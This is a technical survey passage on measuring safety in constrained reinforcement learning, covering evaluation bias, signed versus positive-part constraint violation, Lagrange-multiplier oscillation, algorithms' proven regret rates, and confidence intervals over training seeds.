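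Averaging the clipped totals of many runs does not reduce the upward bias, because every run has the same bias. Running more simulations per policy reduces it, as does combining simulations of the same policy before clipping. Simão and colleagues' algorithms compute a new policy only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled, so a policy can stay in use for many episodes. If a policy lasts 500 episodes and the evaluator runs 1,000 new simulations for each episode, pooling all 500,000 reduces the false excess to less than 0.0002 per episode.

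Clipping the realised costs themselves is much worse, because the result is a rescaled expected cost that does not show whether a policy is over budget. For a policy at the budget, one episode in ten has a cost of 1, which is 0.9 over budget. The other nine have a cost of 0 and count as 0, although each is 0.1 under budget. The average is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 per episode, or 90 over 1,000 episodes. Every policy in the example would score 0.9 times its expected cost, so a policy that uses only half of the budget would still appear to have a total excess of 45.

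### How many evaluation episodes papers use

Sample sizes vary widely. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) evaluates each of three training runs on 20 episodes. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) averages 100 episodes after training, also with three runs. In one comparison, Vignola and colleagues use five evaluation episodes at each training episode. The table applies these sample sizes to a policy exactly at the budget in the two-branch example. The papers' tasks have different costs, so the table's figures do not describe the errors in the papers' results.

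| Evaluation episodes per policy | Used by | Standard error | False excess over 1,000 training episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clipping of realised costs | 0.3 | 90 |
| 5 | Vignola and colleagues | 0.13 | 59 |
| 20 | Keswani and colleagues | 0.067 | 26 |
| 100 | Eckel and colleagues | 0.03 | 12 |
| 1,000 | Simão and colleagues | 0.0095 | 3.8 |

The number of evaluation episodes needed depends on how much their costs vary. If all episodes of a policy cost nearly the same, five may be enough. Rare but large costs require many more. For example, if 30% of a policy's episodes cost 100 and the rest cost nothing, its expected cost of 30 exceeds a budget of 25. An estimate from 20 episodes would nevertheless be within the budget 42% of the time, and an estimate from 100 episodes would be within it 16% of the time.

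Keswani and colleagues divide the average cost by the limit and call a policy safe if the result is at most 1, with no allowance for error. Their algorithm passes on every task, but on some only narrowly, with values between 0.9 and 0.95. On one navigation task, it passes with an average of 0.65, but the standard deviation between the three runs is 1.10, which is only possible if at least one run exceeded the limit.

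### Discounted training and undiscounted evaluation

Many algorithms discount costs during training, so a cost incurred t steps after the start is multiplied by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Evaluators usually add up the undiscounted costs. Keswani and colleagues, for example, define their constraint with discounted costs but evaluate with undiscounted ones. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the algorithms also learn from discounted costs, while the budget of 25 applies to the undiscounted total. Eckel and colleagues use the same symbol for both quantities, so readers have to infer from context which one a number refers to.

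The discounted and undiscounted totals can differ greatly. If an episode has 1,000 steps, γ is 0.99 and the policy incurs the same cost at every step, the discounted total is about a tenth of the undiscounted one. An algorithm that keeps the discounted total at 25 would then have an undiscounted cost of about 250, ten times a limit of 25. Lim and Yoo therefore require the limit to be on the same scale as the cost. No single conversion factor works for every policy, because the discounted total also depends on when costs occur. A cost incurred halfway through this episode counts for less than 1% of its value, so an algorithm can reduce its discounted cost by postponing harm.

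Discounting can also change which algorithm looks best. *SaFormer* (2023) introduced a method that learns from recorded data and tested it with discounted and undiscounted cost limits. The method was competitive with earlier ones under a discounted limit of 400. It still performed well under an undiscounted limit of 4,300, but all the methods it was compared with broke the constraint. The paper attributes these violations to the earlier methods' learning procedure, which becomes unstable without discounting, so the result reflects a change in training as well as in measurement.

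### Costs from earlier policies

Estimating expected cost from the costs recorded during training avoids separate evaluation episodes. But if the policy changes during an episode, the episode's cost does not correspond to the expected cost of any single policy. Lim and Yoo examine an extreme case, in which 2,000 simulated environments run in parallel and the algorithm updates its policy after every 10 steps in each. Many successive policies therefore contribute to the cost of one episode, and earlier policies influence which states the current policy starts from.

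In one test, a simulated robot had to reach a goal with a cost limit of 25. Most updates happened when no episode had just finished, so the standard method reused the cost of the last completed episode. The resulting policies had an average cost of 55. Lim and Yoo then started groups of environments at different stages of the episode, so that every batch covered all the stages, and added up their costs. All the actions in a batch now came from the current policy, and the average cost fell to 27.

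Correcting for estimation error as well brought the cost down to 14 but roughly halved the reward, from 14.6 to 7.6. With 8,000 environments, the estimates were more precise and the correction was smaller. The cost was 21, and the reward fell only from 21.2 to 18.8. Separate tests of the corrections showed that most of the improvement in safety came from the allowance for sampling error, and little from the adjustment for states reached under earlier policies.

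*SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a set of test problems from operations research, reports that algorithms that learn from stored past experience differ between training and evaluation in both reward and constraint satisfaction. It attributes these differences to a mismatch between the current policy and the data used to estimate cost. Algorithms that use only data from the current policy satisfied the constraints more reliably.

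Running a frozen policy separately avoids the mixture, but the evaluator still has to choose which policy to freeze. Many agents add random exploration during learning but not after deployment. The evaluator should freeze the exploring policy to judge safety during learning, or the policy that users will run to judge a finished product.

### Switching off the policy's randomness

Evaluators often remove the randomness from a policy before testing it, so they test a different policy from the one that training produced. They use the mean action if actions are numbers, such as a steering angle, and the most likely action if actions are separate options.

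In the example, the optimal policy chooses A with probability 0.111 in the costly state, so the derandomised policy, which takes the most likely action, always chooses B there. Its expected cost is 0, but it earns only half the optimal safe value. With a budget of 0.5, the optimal policy would choose A with probability 0.556, so the derandomised policy would always choose A. Derandomising would then raise the expected cost from 0.5 to 0.9, above the budget, even though the learned policy was safe.

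Rownak, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control*, study the same problem for continuous actions. They train a controller for a heavy-duty hybrid vehicle, whose battery must finish each trip within 0.2 percentage points of 55% charge. This is a constraint on the final state and not a cost budget, but it raises the same question about evaluation. They prove that

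violation with mean actions ≤ average violation with random actions + ½ · B · (total variance of the actions),

where B limits how strongly the relation between the actions and the final charge can curve. If the relation is a straight line, B is zero and removing the randomness cannot make the violation worse. Otherwise, a controller that passes with random actions may still fail without them. The inequality gives only the largest possible difference, and the actual one may be much smaller. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) analyses the effect of switching off a policy's randomness in CMDPs more generally.

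Rownak and colleagues also describe how this can misdirect training. Their earlier algorithm reduced the penalty on violations whenever the randomised controller stayed within the band. The penalty fell towards zero, while the controller that used mean actions left the band. The new version keeps the penalty at or above a fixed minimum.

### Episodes that end early

In many tasks an episode ends as soon as the agent fails, for example when a walking robot falls over, and this can make a bad policy look safe. Suppose a robot incurs a cost of 0.05 per step. Over 1,000 steps its cost is 50, twice a budget of 25. If it falls after 400 steps, its cost is 20, which is within the budget even though its cost per step is the same.

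The result depends on how the evaluator treats the remaining 600 steps. Lim and Yoo freeze an environment that has ended early until its next scheduled restart, which keeps the computation efficient. If the frozen steps count as zero cost, the total stays at 20. If the evaluator instead restarts the robot immediately and counts all costs up to step 1,000, the total would be about 50.

Episodes that end early can also be overrepresented in the average. Suppose that half of a policy's episodes last 100 steps and cost 5, while the other half last 1,000 steps and cost 50. The expected cost is 27.5. If many environments start together and the evaluator averages only the episodes that finish within the first 500 steps, the average includes only short episodes and the estimate is 5. The evaluator can avoid this error by waiting until every episode that has started is complete. Reporting the average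 episode length alongside the cost shows whether a low cost comes from careful behaviour or from early failure.

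## Whether safe episodes may cancel unsafe ones in the total

A run of K episodes produces K gaps and K expected costs, and papers usually sum each series. The sum can include every episode, so that good ones offset bad ones, or only the bad ones. With offsetting, an algorithm can have a total violation of zero even though half of its policies are unsafe.

### Signed and positive-part sums

Efroni and colleagues define both kinds of total. Written for rewards, with every sum running over the K episodes, they are:

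signed regret = Σ (V* − V(π_k))

positive-part regret = Σ max(V* − V(π_k), 0)

signed violation = Σ (C(π_k) − d)

positive-part violation = Σ max(C(π_k) − d, 0)

The positive-part violation is the total excess. If there are several constraints, Efroni and colleagues compute the violation of each and report the largest.

Papers also call signed sums weak or soft, and positive-part sums strong, hard or cancellation-free. *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines soft violation as max(Σ (C(π_k) − d), 0), translated here into costs. Despite the max, safe episodes still offset unsafe ones, because the formula sets negative values to zero only after adding up the episodes. Preventing this requires setting each negative term to zero before adding.

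A positive-part sum is never smaller than the signed sum of the same series. Any upper limit on positive-part violation is therefore also a limit on signed violation, but not the other way round. The difference between the two is the budget that safe episodes leave unused. For regret, it is the total amount by which unsafe policies beat V*. The duality bound limits that amount to λ* times the excess, which gives

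positive-part regret ≤ signed regret + λ* · positive-part violation.

The same bound implies that a safe policy which leaves some of the budget unused loses at least λ* times that amount in value. Hence, if λ* is above zero,

positive-part violation ≤ signed violation + positive-part regret / λ*.

When λ* is neither very large nor close to zero, a positive-part guarantee on either regret or constraint violation, together with a signed guarantee on the other, is enough to control both. The serious problem arises when both guarantees are signed.

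### A learner that alternates between two policies

Suppose a learner in the two-branch example switches between a cautious policy and an unsafe one. Both take the free reward.

| Episodes | Chance of A in the costly state | Expected cost | Expected value | Gap | Cost minus budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd | 0.056 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Even | 0.167 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.05 | 0.05 |

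Over 1,000 episodes, both signed sums are 0. The cautious episodes contribute all of the positive-part regret, which is 500 × 0.05 = 25, and the unsafe episodes contribute all of the positive-part violation, which is also 25. This learner has the same signed totals as the optimal policy, although it never executes an optimal policy.

The order of the episodes does not affect the final totals. If the learner ran the cautious policy 500 times and then the unsafe one 500 times, its signed violation would fall to −25 and then rise back to 0. It would never be positive, even though every policy in the second half was unsafe.

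The signed sums do describe something real, namely the policy that results from mixing all the policies of the run. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two policies above. Its expected cost is 0.1 and its expected value is 0.2, so the mixture is optimal. It is equivalent to choosing A in the costly state with probability 0.111, the average of 0.056 and 0.167. In general, an agent that draws one of the K policies at random before each episode has

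expected cost = d + signed violation / K

expected value = V* − signed regret / K.

If both signed sums grow more slowly than K, the mixture approaches the optimal safe policy. That is enough for an agent that trains in an accurate simulator and then deploys the mixture. Deploying it requires storing the policies and drawing a new one for every episode. An agent that drew only once would have an even chance of using the policy with cost 0.15 in every episode. The last policy of the run has no such guarantee either, since in this example its safety depends on whether the run stops at an odd or an even episode.

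During learning, whether cancellation is acceptable depends on who bears the cost. The alternating learner incurs 100 costs on average over 1,000 episodes, the same as the optimal policy. If the cost is energy and one operator pays the bill for every episode, alternating does no extra harm. If every episode is a different patient, half of them face a risk of 15% instead of 10%, and the lower risk of the others does not help them. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives automated anaesthesia as a case in which harms do not average out. Zhou and colleagues describe soft violation as the standard notion for budgets and long-run averages.

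Signed violation is also much easier to measure. Adding up the realised costs of the training episodes and subtracting K · d gives an estimate that is correct on average, with no separate evaluation. For the alternating learner, the standard deviation of this estimate after 1,000 episodes is about 9. Positive-part violation requires an estimate for each policy and is subject to the clipping bias.

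### How a Lagrange multiplier produces oscillation

Real algorithms can behave much like the alternating learner. Many safe reinforcement learning methods put a weight λ on the cost, called a Lagrange multiplier, and adjust it as they learn. In each episode, they improve the policy for the combined objective of reward minus λ times cost, and then update the weight:

λ ← max(λ + η · (C(π_k) − d), 0).

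Here η is a step size. The weight rises after an unsafe episode and falls after one that leaves budget unused.

OptDual-CMDP, one of Efroni and colleagues' algorithms, executes the best policy for the current weight λ. In the two-branch example, it always chooses A in the costly state while λ is below 1, and always B while λ is above 1. Suppose the agent already knows p and so doesn't need to explore, η is 0.1, and the agent chooses A when λ is exactly 1. Starting from λ = 0, the run goes as follows.

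| Episodes | λ at the start | Action in the costly state | Expected cost | Change in λ per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13 | 0 | A | 0.9 | +0.08 |
| 14–17 | 1.04 | B | 0 | −0.01 |
| 18 | 1.00 | A | 0.9 | +0.08 |
| 19–26 | 1.08 | B | 0 | −0.01 |
| 27 | 1.00 | A | 0.9 | +0.08 |

From episode 18 on, the agent repeats a cycle of one episode with A and eight with B. It takes the costly action at the optimal frequency of 0.111 but never randomises. Over each cycle, both signed sums are 0, while the positive-part regret and violation each grow by 0.8. After 1,000 episodes, the signed violation is 10.7 and the positive-part violation is 98.4. The signed violation then stays roughly constant, while the positive-part violation grows by about 89 per 1,000 episodes.

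The update rule explains why these methods come with signed guarantees. Unless the clipping at zero takes effect, λ at the end of a run equals η times the signed violation. In this run it is 0.1 × 10.7 = 1.07. Clipping can only make λ larger, so

signed violation ≤ λ / η.

A proof that λ stays bounded therefore also bounds the total signed violation, and if the step size is proportional to 1/√K, that bound is proportional to √K. The argument does not bound the violation in individual episodes.

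A smaller step size does not help in the example. Each increase in λ is still eight times as large as each decrease, so the cycle is the same, and the unsafe phase at the start lasts longer.

OptPrimalDual-CMDP, another algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, changes the policy gradually, so the policy responds to λ with a delay instead of switching suddenly. The probability of A rises while λ is below 1 and peaks when λ reaches 1. The policy is then far over budget, so λ keeps rising while the probability of A falls. By the time the policy is back within budget and λ starts to fall, λ is so high that the policy becomes too cautious. The policy and λ oscillate around the solution without settling on it.

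Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, observed this behaviour in simulations. They generated a random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps, in which reward and safety conflict. When the conflict is weak, the constraint is easy to satisfy and there is little oscillation. The policies of OptPrimalDual-CMDP repeatedly violated the constraint throughout training. A higher learning rate made the oscillation faster, but changing the rate did not make it smaller.

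### Why optimistic linear programming does not rely on cancellation

OptCMDP, the optimistic algorithm by Efroni and colleagues, has no multiplier that carries over from one episode to the next. Before each episode, it does the following:

1. It computes a confidence interval for every transition probability, reward and cost from the data so far.
2. It considers every CMDP that fits these intervals and finds the policy and the CMDP that together give the highest value within the budget. This is a larger version of the linear program for a known model.
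3. It executes that policy for one episode and adds the new data.

Let C̃ and Ṽ be the cost and value of the chosen policy in the chosen CMDP. The program enforces C̃ ≤ d in every episode. If the true CMDP is among the candidates, the optimal safe policy is too, so Ṽ is at least V*. It follows that

C(π_k) − d ≤ C(π_k) − C̃

V* − V(π_k) ≤ Ṽ − V(π_k).

The right-hand sides are estimation errors, so each episode's excess is at most the error in that episode's cost estimate, and the proof does not require offsetting one episode against another. The errors shrink as data accumulate, and their sum grows with the square root of K.

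In the two-branch example, suppose the learner's roughly 95% interval for p after k episodes is 0.9 plus or minus 0.6/√k. Planning with the lower end gives an excess of about 0.067/√k, so the positive-part violation is about 5 after 1,000 episodes and 130 after a million. The oscillating learner, which is given p from the start, would reach about 89,000 after a million episodes.

The disadvantage is the amount of computation, because the algorithm must solve the program in every episode, with on the order of S²AH unknowns for S states, A actions and H steps. With 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, there are about 10,000 unknowns. The variant OptCMDP-bonus reduces this to about 500 by planning with a single estimated model and adding bonuses for uncertainty.

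### Positive-part guarantees for multiplier methods

Efroni and colleagues proved square-root bounds on positive-part regret and violation for their two linear-programming algorithms, but bounded only the signed versions for their two multiplier algorithms. They suspected that the difference was real and not just a weakness of the proof, and left open whether multiplier methods could do better. The question matters in practice because most deep safe reinforcement learning methods use multipliers.

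Müller and colleagues were the first to prove a positive-part guarantee for an efficient primal-dual method, which updates the policy and the multiplier λ together in small steps. In 2023, some of the same researchers had proved such a guarantee for a method that needs more computation per episode. The newer algorithm adds two terms, each with a small weight τ: one rewards the policy for being random, and the other pulls λ towards zero.

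The example shows what these terms do. With the reward for randomness, the best policy no longer switches from A to B at λ = 1. Its probability x of choosing A in the costly state changes smoothly with the weight:

ln(x / (1 − x)) = (1 − λ) / τ.

A fixed weight can now keep the agent at an intermediate x. The pull on λ changes the update to λ ← λ + η · (C(π_k) − d − τλ), so λ stops changing when the expected cost exceeds the budget by τλ. With τ = 0.01, the learner in the oscillation example would settle within about 20 episodes at an expected cost of 0.110. Its positive-part violation after 1,000 episodes would be about 20 instead of 98.

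The remaining excess of 0.01 per episode never goes away, so τ has to be smaller in longer runs, but a smaller τ slows convergence. Müller and colleagues balance these effects by setting τ to K^(−1/7) and letting the cap on the multiplier grow in proportion to K^(1/14). The bound on the excess per episode is then proportional to K^(−1/14), so the bound on the total over K episodes is proportional to K^(13/14), an exponent the paper rounds to 0.93.

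This rate is barely sublinear. For a million episodes, K^(13/14) is about 373,000, while K^(1/2) is 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. Halving the average violation takes 4 times as many episodes at the square-root rate and more than 16,000 times as many at the K^(13/14) rate. If the total positive-part violation is at most B, then at most B/ε episodes can be over budget by ε or more. With ε = 0.01, a B of 1,000 limits such episodes to 100,000 in a million, but a B of 373,000 gives no useful limit because B/ε is about 37 million, more than the total number of episodes.

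The theoretical settings would also perform poorly in practice. For a million episodes, τ would be 0.139, and in the example the learner would settle at an expected cost of about 0.26, more than twice the budget. Müller and colleagues therefore chose their experimental settings by trial, testing six configurations of each algorithm and reporting the best. Over five runs, the original algorithm did better on the signed measures and the new one did better on the positive-part measures. The original's positive-part curves may look sublinear, but the curves will grow linearly because the algorithm's policies keep oscillating.

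Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, reached the square-root rate for both measures by changing how the multiplier is set. In each episode, their algorithm, CPD-PO, sets the multiplier to 0 if an optimistic estimate puts the current policy within the budget, and to (H + 1)/ρ otherwise, where ρ is the largest margin by which any policy stays within the budget. This penalizes unsafe policies without rewarding safe ones for unused budget.

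To see why this prevents cancellation, ignore estimation errors and consider the loss in one episode:

V* − V(π_k) + ((H + 1)/ρ) · excess(π_k).

The duality bound and Slater's condition imply that an unsafe policy can beat V* by at most H/ρ times its excess. The penalty is larger than this maximum gain, so the loss is at least excess/ρ and never negative. The algorithm's policy updates keep the sum of these losses on the order of √K even though the multiplier keeps changing. Since no episode has a negative loss, that sum bounds positive-part regret and violation separately. In the two-branch example, the penalty weight is 3/0.1 = 30, so a policy with an expected cost of 0.15 gains 0.05 in value and pays a penalty of 1.5.

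CPD-PO requires the largest margin, ρ, as an input, which a user who does not know the environment may not have. WC-OPS, the 2025 algorithm by Stradi and colleagues that works without Slater's condition, does not need ρ. It has a square-root bound on positive-part violation. Its regret bound is signed, but for fixed rewards the inequality given earlier converts it into a positive-part bound with λ* as a factor.

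Zuo and colleagues added a safety margin, ε, to Müller and colleagues' approach. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, aims for a budget of d − ε instead of d. In the example, this would move the resting point from d + τλ to d − ε + τλ, so a margin of at least τλ removes the excess. Both τ and the margin shrink roughly in proportion to t^(−1/6) in episode t. The positive-part violation then stays nearly constant, growing at most with powers of the logarithm of K. The margin lowers the reward in every episode, which adds up to a positive-part regret of the order of K^(5/6), or 100,000 for a million episodes.

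The constant may be very large. The proof allows the maximum violation in every episode of an initial phase, whose length includes a factor of H⁹, about two million for H = 5. The prescribed margin is also too large to use. With H = 5, it would still be about 4 after a million episodes, even before multiplying by a factor for problem size and a logarithm, while the total over an episode cannot exceed 5. Zuo and colleagues multiplied the margin by 0.00001 in their experiments. FlexDOME then kept violations near zero in five runs on random CMDPs with 20 states, while the multiplier methods it was compared with kept accumulating them. These results support using a shrinking margin, but they do not test the theorem's settings.

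An earlier algorithm has a better combination of rates than FlexDOME. According to Zuo and colleagues, the algorithm in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* has near-constant positive-part violation and square-root signed regret. For fixed rewards, that also implies square-root positive-part regret. However, the algorithm has to solve a convex optimisation problem in every episode, whereas FlexDOME makes one update that takes little computation and also has a guarantee for the last policy.

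In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) keep the oscillation out of the real environment by running many multiplier updates in the estimated model before each episode, then executing a mixture of the resulting policies. The alternating policies therefore average out within each episode's expected cost. However, their theorems concern violation that is summed over episodes before being clipped at zero, so they do not establish a guarantee for violation clipped in each episode before summing.

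For tasks with too many states to list, Zhou and colleagues prove a hard-violation bound of order √K over K episodes for the policies their algorithm plans. The policies it executes mix in random actions to explore, which raises the bound to order K^(7/8). For a million episodes, K^(7/8) is about 178,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

### Zero violation and the knowledge it requires

Some algorithms guarantee with high probability that every policy in the run is safe, which makes the positive-part violation zero. They differ in the prior knowledge they require.

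*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proposes OptPess-LP, which starts with a policy whose exact expected cost c₀ is known and strictly below the budget d. It adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimates of both reward and cost, which makes the reward estimates optimistic and the cost estimates cautious. The agent follows the known policy until the cautious estimate of that policy's cost falls below the midpoint between c₀ and d. After that, it uses linear programming to find the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose cautious cost estimate is within the budget.

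In the two-branch example, a cautious learner that knows the costs but not p would plan with the highest plausible p. With the same intervals as before, it would never exceed the budget, but it would lose about 0.067/√k in value in episode k, or about 130 over a million episodes. The optimistic learner's total violation was about the same.

The margin of the starting policy has a large effect here too. If that policy always chooses B, c₀ is 0 and the midpoint is 0.05. If c₀ is 0.09, the midpoint is 0.095, and the estimate has to be within 0.005 of the true cost instead of 0.05. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, this takes about 100 times as many. The main term of the regret bound, which grows with √K, becomes ten times as large because it is inversely proportional to the margin. An appendix to the 2021 paper relaxes the requirement that the agent know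 c₀ exactly.

DOPE, an algorithm by Bura and colleagues, also guarantees zero violation with square-root regret, and its bound grows more slowly with the number of states. It too starts from a known safe policy, a requirement that Zhou and colleagues list in their table as a "known safe action set". They list the same requirement for OptCMDP, but Efroni and colleagues assume only that a safe policy exists, not that the agent knows it.

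A "bounded" violation can be a much weaker guarantee when safe episodes offset unsafe ones. The 2021 paper's second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs to know the expected cost of a safe policy, but not the policy itself. Its violation bound applies to the sum of signed violations over all episodes, with a negative total set to zero, so unused budget in some episodes can offset violations in others. The bound does not grow with K, which makes it look similar to FlexDOME's, but the alternating learner would also satisfy it.

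### Proven rates and lower bounds

The table gives each rate as a power of K and omits constants, logarithms and the size of the problem. "Positive" means positive-part. Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm is the one with the uniform-PAC guarantee.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Violation rate at K = 1,000,000 | Assumptions and inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | K^(1/2), positive | K^(1/2), positive | 1,000 | Some safe policy exists |
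| OptPrimalDual-CMDP (2020) | K^(1/2), signed | K^(1/2), signed | 1,000, signed only | Slater's condition; limit on the multiplier |
| OptPess-LP (2021) | K^(1/2), positive | 0 | 0 | Known strictly safe policy and its cost |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | K^(13/14), positive | K^(13/14), positive | 373,000 | Slater's condition; settings depend on the margin |
| Kitamura and colleagues (2024) | K^(6/7), positive | K^(6/7), positive | 139,000 | Slater's condition |
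| CPD-PO (2024) | K^(1/2), positive | K^(1/2), positive | 1,000 | Slater's condition; largest margin |
| WC-OPS (2025) | K^(1/2), signed | K^(1/2), positive | 1,000 | Constraints follow a fixed distribution |
| FlexDOME (2026) | K^(5/6), positive | Nearly constant | Hardly grows with K | Slater's condition; margin of some safe policy |

The OptPess-LP paper defines regret as a signed sum. When every policy is safe, no gap is negative, so this sum equals the positive-part sum.

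Two algorithms with the same rate can have very different bounds. OptCMDP-bonus has the same square-root term as OptCMDP, but a much larger term that does not depend on K. For 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, if every state can lead to every other, that term is about 150 million, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, so the total cannot exceed 5 per episode. For runs of fewer than 30 million episodes, the bound is looser than this limit and therefore uninformative.

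No algorithm can improve on square-root regret in general. An ordinary Markov decision process is a CMDP whose budget is too large to matter, so lower bounds for ordinary problems also apply to CMDPs. Liu, Li and Yang cite a lower bound of order √(SAH³K). Gaps are never negative in ordinary problems, so this bound holds for both signed and positive-part regret. OptCMDP, OptPess-LP and CPD-PO match its dependence on K.

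Violation has no corresponding square-root lower bound for agents with prior knowledge, since OptPess-LP reaches zero with the help of its known safe policy.

Guaranteeing safety also takes more episodes when only the final policy matters. Liu and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds a policy within ε of V*, and at most ε over budget, after about SAH³/ε² episodes. If the policy must not exceed the budget at all, the bound rises to about SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy stays under the budget. Both bounds match known lower bounds up to logarithmic factors, although the second lower bound comes from a closely related problem with discounted rewards and no fixed end. The second bound is larger than the first by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 400 in the two-branch example, where H = 2 and ζ = 0.1.

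## Confidence intervals over repeated training runs

Two runs of the same algorithm on the same task can end with different regret and different expected costs, because the agent's starting parameters and the episodes it experiences are random. A number called the random seed fixes these random choices. Researchers repeat training with several seeds and usually report an average, often with a confidence interval. Papers on CMDPs also use "confidence" in two other senses that don't involve repeated runs.

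### Three uses of the word "confidence"

An algorithm's confidence set is the range of models that fit the data from a single run. OptCMDP's intervals for transition probabilities are one example. Vignola and colleagues use another for systems with continuous states, such as a car. For each state and action, their learned model predicts the next state and gives a standard deviation for the prediction's uncertainty. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value is within a stated number of standard deviations of the prediction for all states, actions and episodes at once. The proof assumes a known limit on how far the real system can differ from an initial model.

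The δ in that statement is a failure probability that the user chooses in advance. Yu and colleagues likewise prove that their bounds on regret and violation hold "with high probability". Such guarantees do not limit how large the violations can be in runs where the bounds fail.

In the third use, an experimenter computes an interval from the results of finished runs. This interval describes the algorithm's average result and does not test whether the confidence sets or the failure probability are correct. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives intervals over runs in its main tables. Its code separately records when the algorithm's confidence sets fail in simulation, where the true model is available for comparison.

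### Why the run is the independent unit

Suppose an experimenter trains an agent ten times and tests each final policy on 1,000 episodes. The experiment has 10,000 test episodes but a sample size of ten, because all the episodes from one run use the same policy. *PAVE* (2026), a study of robot control, states that the independent replicate is the seed, not the test episode.

With n runs and m test episodes per run, the standard error of the average cost is

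√(s_run² / n + s_episode² / (n · m)),

where s_run is the standard deviation of the true expected cost between runs, and s_episode is that of the cost between episodes of one policy. In the two-branch example, suppose the runs average 0.1 with an s_run of 0.03. Since s_episode is about 0.3, the standard error is about 0.010. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give 0.003, less than a third of the correct figure. Testing each policy on a million episodes would barely help, because the first term alone is 0.0095.

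In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) measured both sources of variation for two agents, one with a memory and one without, that had to find a red ball in a small grid world. Reveron-Fonseca trained both agents with the same 30 seeds and tested every final policy three more times with new random numbers. Test noise accounted for 25% of the variation between seeds in the gap between the agents, and real differences between runs accounted for the rest. Detecting a gap of 5 percentage points in success rate would take 43 seeds with one test per run, and still 36 with three.

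*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests ten runs of each method on 1,000 episodes each, summarizes each run as one figure, and correctly computes its confidence intervals from those ten figures.

### The t-interval and the bootstrap

Suppose five runs in the two-branch example end with expected costs of 0.07, 0.09, 0.09, 0.10 and 0.15. The usual 95% interval for the mean, based on Student's t-distribution, takes four steps:

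1. Average the results, which gives 0.10.
2. Compute their standard deviation, dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1. This gives 0.03.
3. Divide by √n to get the standard error, 0.03/√5 = 0.0134.
4. Multiply by the t-multiplier for five runs, 2.776, to get a half-width of 0.037.

The interval extends from 0.063 to 0.137, so the five runs do not show whether the mean cost is within the budget of 0.1. If the experimenter repeated the whole experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true mean.

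The multiplier allows for error in the estimated standard deviation, which can be far too low when there are few runs. It is 12.7 for two runs, 4.30 for three and 2.26 for ten, and approaches 1.96 as the number grows. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) gives a formula that uses 1.96 for any number of runs. For normally distributed results, this interval contains the true mean only 81% of the time with three runs and 88% with five.

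The t-interval assumes that results follow a roughly normal distribution. The bootstrap does not:

1. Draw n results at random from the n runs, allowing the same run to come up more than once.
2. Average them.
3. Repeat these steps many times, for example 10,000.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

For the five runs above, the bootstrap interval is 0.080 to 0.126, less than two-thirds as wide as the t-interval. The bootstrap only reuses observed results, so it tends to understate the uncertainty in small samples. With three runs, one resample in 27 consists of the lowest result drawn three times. That is more than 2.5% of resamples, so the "95%" interval extends from the lowest result to the highest. If the true distribution is symmetric, all three runs fall on the same side of the mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the mean only 75% of the time.

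Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, tested bootstrap confidence intervals. They ran eight algorithms on 14 standard tasks about 334,000 times each, so they knew the true averages almost exactly, and then drew small samples from those runs. For scores combined across tasks, the intervals became reliable only at 10 to 100 runs per algorithm and task, depending on the weight given to each task.

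Rare failures are a problem for both methods. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a task in which about 5% of the runs of DQN, a widely used deep learning algorithm, go very badly. A set of ten runs has about a 60% chance of including no such failure. In the paper's example of ten good runs, the average was far too high and four kinds of interval missed the true mean. About 20 runs were enough for an accurate bootstrap interval. A method with much weaker assumptions produced intervals that included the true mean, but they were so wide that telling DQN apart from another algorithm took up to 1,000 runs, compared with 30 for the bootstrap. Patterson and colleagues recommend the bootstrap by default, and the t-interval if a plot of the results looks roughly normal. It is hard to judge this from a plot of only three or five runs.

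### What the shaded bands in a plot mean

Papers usually plot the average cost or reward over training with a shaded band around it. The band may show one standard deviation, which measures how much individual runs differ, or a confidence interval, which measures how precisely the mean is estimated. As the number of runs grows, the standard deviation band approaches a fixed width, while the confidence interval shrinks towards zero. Readers need the number of runs to convert one into the other.

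| Runs | Half-width of a 95% t-interval, in standard deviations | How often two standard errors either side contain the true mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 82% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 88% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 92% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 94% |

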